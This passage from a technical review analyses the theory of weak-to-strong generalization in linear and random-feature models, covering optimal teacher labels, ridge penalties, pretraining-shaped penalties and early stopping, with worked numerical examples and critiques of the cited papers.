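The multiplier on βᵢ is above 1 exactly when rᵢ > Ω. Where the inputs vary a lot, the teacher should inflate βᵢ, because the student will shrink what it learns. Where they vary little, the teacher should shrink βᵢ, because the student retains almost nothing anyway and a large coefficient mostly adds variance.

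The multipliers depend only on the input variances and N, so they can be computed from unlabelled inputs. But applying them requires the true coefficients, so the result describes the limit of what better labels could achieve, not a way to train a teacher. If all the variances are equal, every rᵢ equals Ω and the true coefficients are the best teacher. They are also the best teacher when N exceeds p, because least squares then does not shrink the coefficients.

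In this example, 800 features are split into three groups, and the student has N = 200 noiseless labels of a target with variance 1. With τ = 9, the retained fractions add up to 90 + 50 + 60 = 200, as required, and Ω is 0.56. The last three columns split the student's error by the group whose coefficients cause it.

| Feature variance | Features | Share of target | Retained fraction | Best multiplier | Error, true labels | Error, weak group deleted | Error, best teacher |
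|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.184 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Total | 800 | 1.00 | | | 0.368 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

The best teacher reduces the error by a quarter. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 600 weak features, whose coefficients it cuts by 90%.

### Deleting weak features

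A simpler teacher uses the true coefficients for some features and zero for the rest. The paper models a weak teacher this way, since it has fewer features than the student. If the teacher deletes feature i from the labels, the student loses all of that feature's signal, which adds λᵢβᵢ² to its error. Keeping the feature adds λᵢβᵢ²(1 − rᵢ)²/(1 − Ω), so deleting it is better when (1 − rᵢ)² > 1 − Ω. In the example, 1 − Ω is 0.44. The weak group has (1 − rᵢ)² = 0.81, so deleting it helps. The middle group has 0.25, so the teacher should keep it, even though the best multiplier for that group is below 1.

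The weak features account for only 0.10 of the target's variance but 0.184 of the error under true labels. The student would have lower error if these features had no effect on the labels, because it mostly misattributes their effect to other features.

Ildiz and colleagues describe this as weak-to-strong generalization, but they mean that the student beats one trained on true labels, not that it beats its teacher. A teacher that is exact except for its deleted features has an error equal to the deleted signal, and the student's error is that amount plus a nonnegative term. In the example, the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's is 0.284. PGR is still 0.69, because the student trained on true labels, which is supposed to be the ceiling, has an even higher error.

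A teacher whose coefficients are too large can have a higher error than its student. Suppose the target depends only on 100 features with variance 99, another 15,000 features have variance 1, and N is again 200. The retained fractions are 0.5 and 0.01, Ω is 0.13, and the best teacher multiplies the true coefficients by 1.735. This teacher's error is 0.54, but its student's is 0.13, compared with 0.29 for a student trained on true labels. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a teacher.

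The paper claims that weak labels beat true labels "under the same data budget", but this budget includes only the student's labels. A teacher with exactly the right coefficients on the features it keeps would need unlimited data. The paper shows that a large enough finite sample also works, but that sample can be larger than the student's. In the three-group example, a teacher that fits the 200 stronger features by least squares needs at least 367 true labels before its student beats one trained on 200 true labels. Training the strong model directly on those 367 labels would reduce its error to 0.15.

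The model also puts the teacher at a disadvantage by adding the same noise to its outputs as to the true labels, whereas a real teacher's outputs contain no fresh noise. With σ² = 0.1 in the three-group example, this noise adds 0.127 to the error, more than the 0.092 by which the best teacher reduces it. The added noise matters for one of the paper's negative results, that the student never does better than with true labels if the teacher uses all p features and has more than p true labels. (The paper prints the inequalities for the sample sizes the wrong way round.) The result holds in the model because such a teacher's coefficients scatter around the truth, which can only increase the student's error. It can fail if the pseudo-labels are noiseless and the true labels are noisy.

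### Why the exponent stays the same

For the scaling law, Ildiz and colleagues assume that the variances fall as λᵢ = i^(−α) and the signal as λᵢβᵢ² = i^(−γ), with α and γ above 1, and let p go to infinity. With true labels, the error then falls as N^(−(γ−1)) if γ < 2α + 1, and as N^(−2α) if γ > 2α + 1. They prove that the best teacher and the best choice of deleted features both give the same exponents.

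Under these assumptions, Ω tends to 1 − 1/α and the thresholds grow in proportion to N, so the best teacher is sparser when there is less data. For α = 2, the best teacher enlarges roughly the first 0.64N coefficients and shrinks the rest, while the best deletion rule removes all coefficients after about the first 0.99N.

The key step in the proof is to bound the best student's error from below by keeping only the variance term and, when γ < 2α + 1, only the features between the two thresholds. In that range rᵢ is close to neither 0 nor 1, so each feature contributes at least a fixed fraction of its signal, which is about N^(−γ). The number of features in this range is proportional to N, so together they contribute at least a constant times N^(1−γ), which is the rate for true labels. When γ > 2α + 1, the strong features alone give the bound of N^(−2α).

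The formulas above also give a shorter argument. For feature i, the ratio of the error under the best teacher to the error under true labels is

Ω / [rᵢ² + Ω/(1 − Ω) × (1 − rᵢ)²]

This is never below the smaller of Ω and 1 − Ω. Since Ω tends to a constant strictly between 0 and 1, better labels can reduce the error by at most a constant factor. For α = 2, they can at most halve the error.

The paper's main example has α = 2 and γ = 1.5. Without noise, and with p much larger than N, the formula gives an error that is 38% lower with the best teacher and 36% lower with the best deletion. Because the error falls as N^(−0.5), the best labels reduce the error as much as about 2.6 times as many true labels would, and this ratio does not grow with N. The best teacher is therefore still useful at scale, even though it is "unable to improve the scaling law".

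The simulations agree with this. Ildiz and colleagues varied N from 50 to 450. With p = 5,000, the errors follow straight lines on logarithmic axes, as a power law should. With p = 500, the lines bend as N approaches p. This evidence matters because the exponents are proved for the error formula, and the theorem on the formula's accuracy does not extend them to the student's actual error. That theorem requires variances bounded away from zero, and variances that follow a power law violate this condition as p grows.

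The result also requires label noise that shrinks at least as fast as the rest of the error. With fixed noise, the ridgeless student's error cannot fall below σ²(α − 1) in the limit, no matter which teacher is used. A penalty can prevent this. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that a regularized student's error can fall at a faster rate than its teacher's.

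### A teacher trained on different inputs

In the paper's second setting, the teacher is itself a minimum-norm fit, to n noisy true labels with n less than p. Its inputs come from a distribution with variances λ′ᵢ, while the student's training and test inputs have variances λᵢ. Let qᵢ be the fraction of βᵢ that the teacher retains, computed like rᵢ but from λ′ᵢ and n. When the two distributions share the same axes, the teacher's coefficient has mean qᵢβᵢ and variance

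vᵢ = (σ_T² + E_T)qᵢ²/(nλ′ᵢ)

where σ_T² is the noise in the true labels and E_T is the teacher's error on its own input distribution. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives the student's error:

Σ λᵢ(1 − rᵢqᵢ)²βᵢ² + Σ λᵢrᵢ²vᵢ + Ω/(1 − Ω) × [σ² + Σ λᵢ(1 − rᵢ)²(qᵢ²βᵢ² + vᵢ)]

The true coefficients now shrink twice, by qᵢ when the teacher is trained and then by rᵢ when the student is trained. In the three-group example, a teacher trained on 200 noiseless true labels from the student's distribution has an error of 0.37, and its student, trained on 200 noiseless pseudo-labels, has an error of 0.48. A trained teacher shrinks the strong coefficients that the best teacher would enlarge.

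A shift in the teacher's inputs can help the student if it hides the right features from the teacher. If the 600 weak features are constant in the teacher's data, 200 noiseless labels determine the other coefficients exactly, and the teacher never learns the weak ones. This has the same effect as the deletion that lowered the student's error to 0.284. Other work on shifted inputs mostly studies the harm they cause.

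Ildiz and colleagues also extend the unchanged exponent to shifted inputs by asserting, incorrectly, that changing the teacher is equivalent to training on true labels with differently distributed inputs. A counterexample has two test features with variance 1, true coefficients (1, 0), and a student with one noiseless label. If the training input has the same distribution as the test input, the student's average error is at least 1/2 for every possible teacher. If the first training feature has variance 4 instead, a true label gives an average error of 1/3. The error can fall below 1/2 because shifting the input distribution changes which directions the student retains, which changing the labels cannot do. The negative result therefore holds for better labels but remains unproved for better inputs.

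The simulations of the two-stage formula use p = 100 with n = N from 1 to 100, and p = 1,000 with n = N from 50 to 900. The true coefficients all equal 1, and α is 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The formula matches the measured errors well, but both stages use the same power-law variances, so these runs do not test it under a shift between stages.

### The image experiment

Ildiz and colleagues also tested neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each student was a pretrained ResNet-50. The teachers were three-layer convolutional networks with 28,286, 58,342 and 127,094 parameters. Each student was more accurate than its teacher, but none was more accurate than a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the true labels.

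This is the reverse of the deletion result, in which the student beats training on true labels but loses to its teacher. The paper attributes this to the small networks keeping features that they should drop according to the theory. That is possible, but the experiment did not measure which features the teachers used or compare them with a teacher that followed the rule.

The teachers also labelled the same images they had been trained on. A network is usually more accurate on its training images than on new ones, so the students probably learned from better labels than their teachers' test accuracy suggests. Some of the students' advantage over their teachers may come from this, and finding out how much would require a test with fresh images.

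## A student that corrects the teacher's regularization

In the theory of Ildiz and colleagues, only a shortage of labels shrinks the student's coefficients. Moniri and Hassani add an explicit ridge penalty at both stages and find two ways a student can outperform its teacher. The student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty was too small, or its penalty can suit the task better than the teacher's does. An obvious objection to the first kind of gain is that one could have given the teacher the right penalty.

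### The two errors

The inputs have d independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1. The true coefficients are also Gaussian, with no preferred direction and a squared length of 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The teacher fits n true labels with noise variance σ² and penalty λ_t. The student fits the teacher's outputs on N fresh inputs with penalty λ_s. In the proportional limit, d, n and N grow while the ratios γ_t = d/n and γ_s = d/N stay fixed.

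Although every feature has the same variance, a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others. The ridge factor s/(s + λ) therefore varies too, with s now the sample variance along a direction. In the limit, the values of s follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which depends only on γ. The errors need two averages over it:

m₁ = average of 1/(s + λ) = [√((1 + γ + λ)² − 4γ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ)

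m₂ = average of 1/(s + λ)², which is minus the derivative of m₁ with respect to λ

With both averages taken at the teacher's λ_t and γ_t,

teacher error = λ_t²m₂ + σ²γ_t(m₁ − λ_t m₂)

The first term is the squared bias from shrinking the truth, and the second is the variance from label noise. (The paper adds σ² to both models' errors because it scores them against noisy labels.)

The paper's formula for the student is long, but it can be rearranged into something more readable:

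1. The squared distance between a model's coefficients and the truth is 1 − 2 × overlap + squared length, where the overlap is the inner product with the true coefficients.
2. The teacher's overlap is a = 1 − λ_t m₁, the average fraction it retains. Its squared length is b = a + (σ²γ_t − λ_t)(m₁ − λ_t m₂), which includes the noise it has fitted.
3. The student's sample is independent of the teacher's, so its directions are random relative to the teacher's coefficients. It therefore keeps a fraction p of the overlap and a fraction q of the squared length, wherever the teacher's mistakes lie. Here p is the average of s/(s + λ_s) and q is the average of its square, both at γ_s.

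This gives

teacher error = 1 − 2a + b

student error = 1 − 2pa + qb

Shrinking the coefficients costs overlap but also removes length. The student wins if the teacher's coefficients are long enough relative to their overlap with the truth. The relative excess is

K = b/a − 1 = (σ²γ_t − λ_t) / √((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t)

K is positive exactly when λ_t is below σ²γ_t, the best penalty for the teacher. An ordinary ridge student can only shrink the teacher's coefficients further. This can correct an under-regularized teacher, whose coefficients are too large, but not an over-regularized one, whose coefficients are already too small.

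If the teacher already has the best penalty, K is zero and b equals a. The student's error then exceeds the teacher's by a(1 − 2p + q), which is a times the average squared fraction that the student removes. Any shrinkage increases the error, so the best student is an exact copy of the teacher.

### Which penalties win

With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student multiplies each of the teacher's coefficients by 1/(1 + λ_s), and its best penalty is λ_s = K. For example, if d = 500, n = 2,000, σ² = 1 and the teacher has no penalty, then a = 1, b = 4/3 and K = 1/3, and the teacher's error is 0.333. A student with a penalty of 1/3 keeps three quarters of each of the teacher's coefficients and has an error of 0.25.

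A student with finitely many pseudo-labels, but more pseudo-labels than coefficients (γ_s < 1), shrinks some directions more than others. This reduces the gain, but the student can still beat any under-regularized teacher because a small enough penalty always helps. With N = 2,000 in this example, the student beats the teacher at every penalty between 0 and 0.75.

An overparameterized student (γ_s > 1) loses part of the teacher even without a penalty, since N inputs cannot determine d coefficients. The teacher's excess length must be large enough to pay for this loss:

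K > 1 / (4γ_s − 1 − 4√(γ_s² − γ_s))

The right-hand side is 1/3 when γ_s is just above 1, 0.74 at γ_s = 2, and close to 1 when pseudo-labels are very scarce. The paper misprints this condition; the version here follows from its error formula. If K is above the threshold but below 1, the student beats the teacher only when the penalty is in an intermediate range. If K is above 1, the teacher is worse than a model that always predicts zero, and every penalty helps.

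Moniri and Hassani's overparameterized simulation has N = 416 and σ² = 4, with d and n as before. The teacher's best penalty is then 1, but the student can outperform the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below about 0.33. If the teacher's penalty is 0.3, the student's penalty must be between 0.05 and 0.78 for the student to do better. The table compares this case with the earlier one.

| Pseudo-labels | σ² | Teacher's penalty | Teacher error | Student's best penalty | Student error | Error of retuned teacher |
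|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.23 | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| 416 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.701 | 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.531 |

The overparameterized student gains less than 3%, while retuning the teacher would cut the error by a quarter.

Moniri and Hassani say that overparameterization loses information, so the student needs more regularization to outperform the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi reply that losing information can itself help when the input variances are unequal. They write that when the variances are equal, a student cannot improve on its teacher without an explicit ridge penalty. This is slightly too strong, because such a penalty is not needed to improve on a teacher that is worse than useless, with an error above 1. Without a penalty, p and q both equal 1/γ_s, and the student's error minus the teacher's is (1 − 1/γ_s)(2a − b), which is negative for such a teacher.

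### The simulations

Moniri and Hassani simulated a grid of penalty pairs with 500 features, averaging over ten runs. The measured differences between student and teacher closely follow the formula in both regimes.

They also used the formula to plot the student's error against γ_t, with γ_s = 0.1. If the teacher has no penalty, the error peaks at γ_t = 1, where the teacher has exactly as many labels as coefficients and its variance diverges. This is the "double descent" seen in ordinary regression, carried over from the teacher to the student. The best teacher penalty removes the peak, but with a penalty 15% as large, the error still rises and then falls.

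All of this uses synthetic data generated from the model itself. In the published version, Moniri and Hassani add that the result should depend only on the mean and covariance of the inputs, which would extend it beyond Gaussian features. They leave the details to future work.

Experiments on real data in a closely related setting provide some support. In *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) retrained ridge models on their own predictions for the original training inputs, with the same penalty. They used two tabular datasets and image features from a pretrained ResNet-18. Retraining on the predictions alone helped only when the penalty was small, as the theory suggests.

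### Why not retune the teacher?

In the basic model, the objection is correct, and it applies to more than ridge students. When the true coefficients are Gaussian with no preferred direction, ridge regression with penalty σ²γ_t gives their posterior mean given the teacher's data, which has the lowest possible expected squared error. The student's inputs and labels add no information about the coefficients beyond what is in the teacher's data. So no student can beat a well-tuned teacher on average unless it uses other knowledge.

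The same holds for Zeinalpour and Najafi's result. In their setup, the true coefficients also have no preferred direction, and the teacher has no penalty. Their student is linear in the true labels, and no method that is linear in those labels has a lower average error than a ridge teacher with the right penalty.

The argument fails when the truth does have a preferred direction, because one ridge penalty may then give the wrong pattern of shrinkage. Suppose there are 101 inputs, one with variance 1 and 100 with variance 0.1, and the target is the first input. The teacher has 200 labels with noise variance 2. Assume an orthogonal design, meaning that the inputs are exactly uncorrelated in each training sample and have these variances there too. Each stage then multiplies a coefficient by s/(s + λ). If the final model retains a fraction k₁ of the strong coefficient and k₂ of the weak ones,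 its error is

(1 − k₁)² + 0.01k₁² + k₂²

The first term is lost signal, and the other two are noise from the strong input and the 100 weak inputs.

| Model | Penalty | k₁ | k₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.267 |
| Student | 0.15, after the teacher's 0.10 | 0.91 × 0.87 = 0.79 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.090 |
| Retuned teacher | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.121 |

The student's error is about a quarter lower than that of the retuned teacher, which has the best possible single penalty. The student keeps more of the signal and less of the noise. A single penalty that kept 0.79 of the strong coefficient would also keep 0.27 of the weak ones. Two rounds of regularization separate strong from weak directions more sharply because the fractions kept in each round multiply, and both fractions are smaller in the weak directions.

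Dang and colleagues find that this kind of gain can occur in practice, but not reliably. Their main method trains the student on a weighted mix of true labels and the teacher's predictions. The weight on the predictions can be negative, which lets the student undo excessive shrinkage. With the best weight, the student beats the teacher at every penalty where a small change in that penalty would alter the teacher's error. Mixing doesn't help at the teacher's best penalty, but mixing at a different penalty can beat even the best teacher. It beat the best ordinary ridge model on two of four datasets (blog comments and air quality) and not on the other two (crime rates and CIFAR-10 images). Because the student also sees the true labels, this is not weak-to-strong generalization.

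These gains do not require a second model. In the 101-input example, the teacher's developer could run the second round on the teacher itself, or drop the weak inputs and reduce the error to about 0.01. The objection therefore still holds in a broader form, which is that the developer should improve the teacher's whole procedure, not just its penalty.

In the safety problem, however, the teacher stands for human supervisors, and nobody can refit them with a larger penalty, so a student that corrects their errors could still be useful. But the pseudo-labels can't be used to choose the student's penalty, because a student that copies the teacher exactly gets a perfect score on any test that the teacher labels. Finding the best penalty requires some true labels or knowledge of how noisy the teacher's training was. The same problem arises with early stopping, which can act as an implicit penalty.

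### A penalty shaped by pretraining

Moniri and Hassani's second setting gives the student knowledge that the teacher lacks. The teacher still uses ordinary ridge regression, but the student minimizes

average squared residual + λ_s‖Γ⁻¹β‖²

where β is the student's coefficient vector and Γ is a fixed matrix. If Γ is large in some direction, coefficients in that direction cost little.

This is equivalent to training the last layer of a pretrained two-layer linear network. The first layer multiplies the input by Γ and stays fixed, and training fits output weights α with an ordinary ridge penalty, so that β = Γα. If the first layer doubles a feature, an output weight half as large produces the same coefficient and incurs a quarter of the penalty. Pretraining that amplifies the useful features therefore reduces the penalty on the correct coefficients. Γ is thus a simple formal version of a better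 pretrained model. It changes how heavily each function is penalized, but the student can still represent exactly the same functions as the teacher.

The paper assumes that pretraining has amplified one direction, u, very strongly. In the limit, the student pays no penalty along u and the usual penalty in every other direction. The quality of the pretraining is ζ, the cosine of the angle between u and the true coefficients, so ζ² is the share of the truth's squared length that lies along u. Relative to the ordinary ridge student, the error falls by

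ζ²a[2(1 − a)λ_s m₁ + aλ_s²m₂]

with m₁ and m₂ taken at the student's λ_s and γ_s. This quantity is never negative. The student can now shrink the noise in the other directions heavily without losing the signal along u.

As a result, the student can beat a teacher that uses the best penalty, and even some over-regularized teachers. The next table applies the formula to one of the paper's simulated settings, with d = 500, n = N = 2,000, σ² = 1 and a well-tuned teacher whose error is 0.236. The fourth column shows the ceiling, calculated similarly for the strong model trained directly on the teacher's 2,000 true labels, also with its best penalty.

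| ζ | Student's best penalty | Student error | Ceiling error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.236 | undefined |
| 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.225 | 0.192 | 0.26 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.173 | 0.119 | 0.54 |
| 0.98 | 7 | 0.089 | 0.034 | 0.73 |

Moniri and Hassani simulated each of these four values of ζ once, and the errors match the theoretical curves. They conclude from the plot that the student never beats the teacher when ζ is small. But the formula implies that this underparameterized student gains something for any ζ above zero if the penalty is small enough, though the gain may be too small to see.

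Their conclusion does hold for an overparameterized student, which has to make up for the information it loses. With N = 416 and all else unchanged, ζ must exceed about 0.84. They simulated this case at ζ = 0.88, again over a grid of penalties, and found pairs of penalties for which the student outperforms the teacher.

The retuning objection does not apply to the weighted case, because no choice of λ_t gives the teacher information about u. A developer could train the teacher with the same weighted penalty, but that would amount to replacing it with the strong model. The ceiling column shows that this is the better choice when true labels are available, but when only the teacher's outputs are available, the student still improves on the teacher.

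But the larger gains require pretraining to have already found a direction close to the truth. A random direction in 500 dimensions typically has a ζ of about 0.04. At ζ = 0.89, a single pretrained direction already contains 79% of the truth's squared length, and the student mainly needs to learn the sign and size of one coefficient from the teacher. This may fairly describe fine-tuning a model that already has the relevant ability, but the paper assumes this alignment and does not derive it from a pretraining process or measure it in a real network.

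## Early stopping in random-feature networks

Early stopping can regularize a model as a penalty does. Medvedev and colleagues prove that early stopping lets a student outperform a teacher that differs from it only in width. Both models are random-feature networks with first-layer weights from the same distribution, and neither is pretrained. The teacher trains on unlimited, noiseless true labels, so all of its error comes from its small width.

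The teacher's output weights already give the lowest error possible with its features, so retuning the teacher, as one could in Moniri and Hassani's basic model, would not help here.

### How training filters the teacher

The student starts at zero and trains by gradient descent, with very small steps, on unlimited pseudo-labels. If it is infinitely wide, its training splits into separate directions e₁, e₂, and so on. These are functions of the input that have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ_k, the average squared coefficient of a random unit along e_k. Let g_k be the teacher's coefficient along e_k and h_k(t) the student's at time t. Then

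dh_k/dt = λ_k(g_k − h_k), with h_k(0) = 0

and the solution is

h_k(t) = (1 − e^(−λ_k t)) g_k

The student moves towards the teacher in every direction, but at different speeds. In direction k, with eigenvalue λ_k, it reaches half the teacher's coefficient at time 0.69/λ_k, so a direction with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long. Stopping early leaves the student's coefficients in the slow directions near zero.

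Suppose the target is a single direction with coefficient 1 and eigenvalue 1. The teacher's coefficient there is 0.9, and it also has spurious coefficients in other directions, with eigenvalue 0.01, whose squares add up to 0.09. Its error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.1. At time 5, the student has learned 1 − e^(−5) = 99.3% of the first coefficient and 1 − e^(−0.05) = 4.9% of the others. Its error is

(1 − 0.993 × 0.9)² + 0.049² × 0.09 = 0.0112 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.0115

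| Stopping time | Student's coefficient on the target | Error on the target | Error from spurious directions | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.0112 | 0.0002 | 0.0115 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

Of the 0.0115 that remains at time 5, 0.01 is the square of the teacher's own shortfall, 1 − 0.9. The student can't remove this part, because the pseudo-labels contain only 0.9 of the target. Training forever brings back the spurious coefficients and returns the teacher's error of 0.1. The best stopping time is about 7.3, with an error of 0.0106, but any stop after about 1.4 beats the teacher. (The best ridge penalty would leave 0.021, because it separates fast from slow directions less sharply.)

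The values 0.9 and 0.09 follow from the teacher's error. The teacher is the closest function to the target that its features can form, so its error is uncorrelated with its output. If the target has mean square 1 and the teacher's mean squared error is L, then the teacher's coefficient on the target is 1 − L, and the squares of its spurious coefficients add up to L(1 − L). A student that fully learns the teacher's coefficient on the target and none of the spurious ones has an error of L², which gives the quadratic rates below.

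### Why the mistakes are slow to learn

Early stopping, like a ridge penalty, works only if the target lies in the strong direction. If the two eigenvalues were swapped, no stopping time would bring the student's error below 0.1.

The simplest case in which the order is right is a linear network, where each unit outputs a random weighted sum of the inputs. The directions are then the rescaled inputs, and the eigenvalues are the inputs' variances. Suppose the target is an input with variance 1, and there are 1,000 other inputs with variance 0.01. A teacher with about 84 units typically has the coefficients in the example above. Each unit mixes all 1,001 inputs, and 84 units are too few to separate them. The teacher can weight its units to partly cancel the unwanted inputs, but a small amount of each remains.

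The teacher's 1,000 small mistakes add up to nearly all of its error. The student learns each one a hundred times more slowly than it learns the target, however many there are. This assumes that the target lies in the few directions in which the random features vary most, and that the mistakes are spread over many directions in which they vary little. Medvedev and colleagues prove the second part for their networks but assume the first.

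### The theorems

Their general bound covers any set of teacher features. Choose a cut-off that includes all the target's directions. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue among the target's directions, λ_next the largest eigenvalue beyond the cut-off, and κ a share of the teacher's error that is guaranteed to lie beyond the cut-off. For a target with mean square 1 and stopping time T,

student error ≤ [1 − κ(1 − λ_next²T²)] L + e^(−λ_min T)/(2 − e^(−λ_min T))

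The first term is the part of the teacher's error that the student does not remove, and the second is the error that remains because the student has not finished learning the target. In the example, κ is 0.9 and the bound is 0.0136, fairly close to the actual value of 0.0115. The bound is useful when the eigenvalues drop sharply after the target's directions, because a single stopping time can then make both λ_next T and e^(−λ_min T) small.

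In the theorem for linear networks, the target depends on k inputs with variance 1, and N other inputs have variance N^(−2/3). The teacher has M = N^(2/3) units, so N = 1,000 gives 100 units and a variance of 0.01. With probability at least 0.99, a student stopped at a time of order log M has error at most of order kL², up to logarithmic factors, where L is the teacher's error. In this setup, the teacher's error falls roughly as 1/√M and the student's as 1/M.

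Both errors vanish as the networks grow, which is somewhat artificial. Another version of the theorem keeps the teacher's error L constant by increasing the number of weak inputs as the teacher widens, and bounds the student's error by 100L². This bound is below L only if L is below 0.01, and when L is 0.1 it is no better than the error from always predicting zero. The factor of 100 probably comes from the proof, since the simulations below give a constant close to 1.

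The ReLU theorem concerns networks whose units output u·x when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs and first-layer weights are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. The directions are now spherical harmonics, polynomials on the sphere grouped by degree. Degree 1 contains the linear functions, and degree 2 contains products such as x₁x₂. Higher degrees generally have smaller eigenvalues, so the student learns simple functions first. Odd degrees above 1 have eigenvalue zero, so these networks cannot learn them. The target must therefore be a linear function plus an even polynomial.

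If the polynomial has degree k and the teacher has at least order d^(2k) units, then with high probability a suitably stopped student has an error of at most

constant × (log²M + log²L)/√M × L

where the constant depends on d and k. The factor 1/√M comes from choosing the cut-off well. If λ is the eigenvalue at the cut-off, the share of the teacher's error that lies within it is at most about 1/(λ²M), and the student learns that share along with the target. Of the error beyond the cut-off, the student has picked up a fraction of about λ² by the time it stops. Setting λ² to 1/√M balances the two.

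To restate this as a power of L, Medvedev and colleagues show that the teacher's error is at least of order M^(−1.02) when d is above 200, so 1/√M is at most of order L^0.49 and the student's error is at most of order L^1.49, again up to logarithmic factors. The exponent approaches 1.5 as d grows. This last step assumes Gaussian universality.

### Gaussian universality

A ReLU unit has one coefficient for each spherical harmonic, all of which depend on the same weight vector u. The coefficients on x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are proportional to u₁, u₂ and u₁u₂, respectively. These three coefficients are uncorrelated across random units, yet the first two determine the third. Gaussian universality is the assumption that replacing all the coefficients with independent Gaussian numbers of the same variances does not change the models' errors. The ReLU network then behaves like a linear network with infinitely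 many inputs, for which formulas exist.

This assumption is plausible for a reason similar to the central limit theorem. The errors depend on sums over many coefficients, and the finer dependence between coefficients tends to have little effect on such sums. Medvedev and colleagues cite several studies in which the assumption held empirically. Other researchers have proved versions of it for models trained once, but the student here learns from the output of another fitted model.

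### Simulations

Medvedev and colleagues simulated ReLU teachers with 16 to 256 units and students with 16,384 units, using a linear target and five random seeds. For linear networks, they set N = M^(3/2), as in the theorem, and computed the infinitely wide student from the training solution. For each teacher width, they took the student's lowest error over all stopping times and fitted it as a power of the teacher's error.

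| Network | Input dimension | Teacher units | Fitted student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 16–256 | 0.76 L^1.55 |
| ReLU | 32 | 16–256 | 1.18 L^1.85 |
| ReLU | 64 | 16–256 | 1.20 L^1.90 |
| Linear, one target input | about M^(3/2) | 128–4,096 | 1.12 L^2.03 |

The linear fit matches the theorem. With 10 or 100 target inputs instead of one, the ratio of the student's error to L² still approached about 1 for wide teachers, so the factor k in the bound also seems to be an artefact of the proof.

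The ReLU fits are harder to interpret. Medvedev and colleagues attribute the low exponent at d = 16 to students that were not wide enough. They found that doubling the student's width made more difference when the teacher's error was small, and they suspect the true exponent is 2. But each fit uses five teacher widths, and some teachers had errors as high as 0.8, far from the limit of vanishing error that the theorem describes.

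The teachers at d = 32 were also narrower than the theorem requires, which for a linear target is on the order of d² units, or about 1,000. The widest teacher had 256. The students still improved on their teachers, which suggests that the requirement is too strict.

### Bias and variance of the stopped student

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study the same two-step procedure but replace the bounds with deterministic equivalents. Their formulas depend on a number ν that solves

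λ₁/(λ₁ + ν) + λ₂/(λ₂ + ν) + … = M

Ildiz and colleagues' τ solves the same equation, with the number of labels in place of the number of features. Having too few features therefore acts like a ridge penalty of ν on the teacher. The teacher has the capacity to fit directions with eigenvalues well above ν but not those well below it.

The formulas are simplest when all of the target's directions have the same eigenvalue λ. The teacher's error is then L = ν/(λ + ν), and the student's error is the sum of

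squared bias: [L + (1 − L)e^(−λt)]²

variance: L(1 − L) × R(t)

R(t) is a weighted average of (1 − e^(−λ_i t))² over all directions, with weights λ_i/(λ_i + ν)². The weight is largest when λ_i equals ν, at the edge of the teacher's capacity. Variance means the spread in the student's predictions when the teacher draws different random features.

During training, the squared bias falls from 1 to L², and the variance rises from 0 to L(1 − L). At the end they sum to L, the teacher's error. The student has a lower error than the teacher if training stops when the squared bias has nearly finished falling and the variance has barely begun to rise. For the linear teacher with 84 units, ν is about 0.11. At time 5, the squared bias is 0.0112 and the variance is 0.0003.

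### The quadratic rate for ReLU networks

Oliveira and Paquette apply these formulas to ReLU networks as the input dimension d grows, with a teacher of M = d^a units. The target is a spherical harmonic of degree k. There are about d^k directions of degree k, each with eigenvalue about d^(−k−1), and ν is about d^(−a−1). If a is at most k, the teacher has too few units to learn the target, and its error L does not vanish. If a is above k, L is about d^(k−a). For example, with a quadratic target and d³ units, L is about 1/d.

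The student's error at a suitable stopping time is then of order L². The argument runs as follows:

1. Stop at T = log(M/L)/λ, where λ is the target's eigenvalue. The student still lacks only a fraction L/M of the teacher's coefficient on the target, so the squared bias is almost exactly L².
2. By then the student has also learned the teacher's mistakes up to degree k. In the average R(T), these directions have a combined weight of about d^(2k+1), and all directions together have about d^(2a+1). The learned share is about d^(−2(a−k)), or L².
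3. The higher degrees carry most of the weight, but the student has hardly started on them. They add at most about L² log²d to R(T).
4. The variance is therefore at most about L × L² log²d. This is far below L², so the bias dominates.

The same result holds for other non-polynomial activation functions, as long as the target's degree is one the network can learn. For tanh, the degree must be odd.

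This sharpens the earlier result in two ways. First, the exponent rises to 2, which a separate lower bound from Medvedev and colleagues shows is the best possible. Second, the gain starts with much narrower teachers. Oliveira and Paquette calculate that, at the same stopping time, the earlier bound guarantees an improvement only when M is above about d^(2k), whereas their formula gives one as soon as M grows faster than d^k. For a quadratic target in 100 dimensions, these thresholds are roughly 100 million and 10,000 units. The lower threshold also explains why the simulated students could improve on teachers too narrow for the earlier theorem.

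### How precisely one must stop

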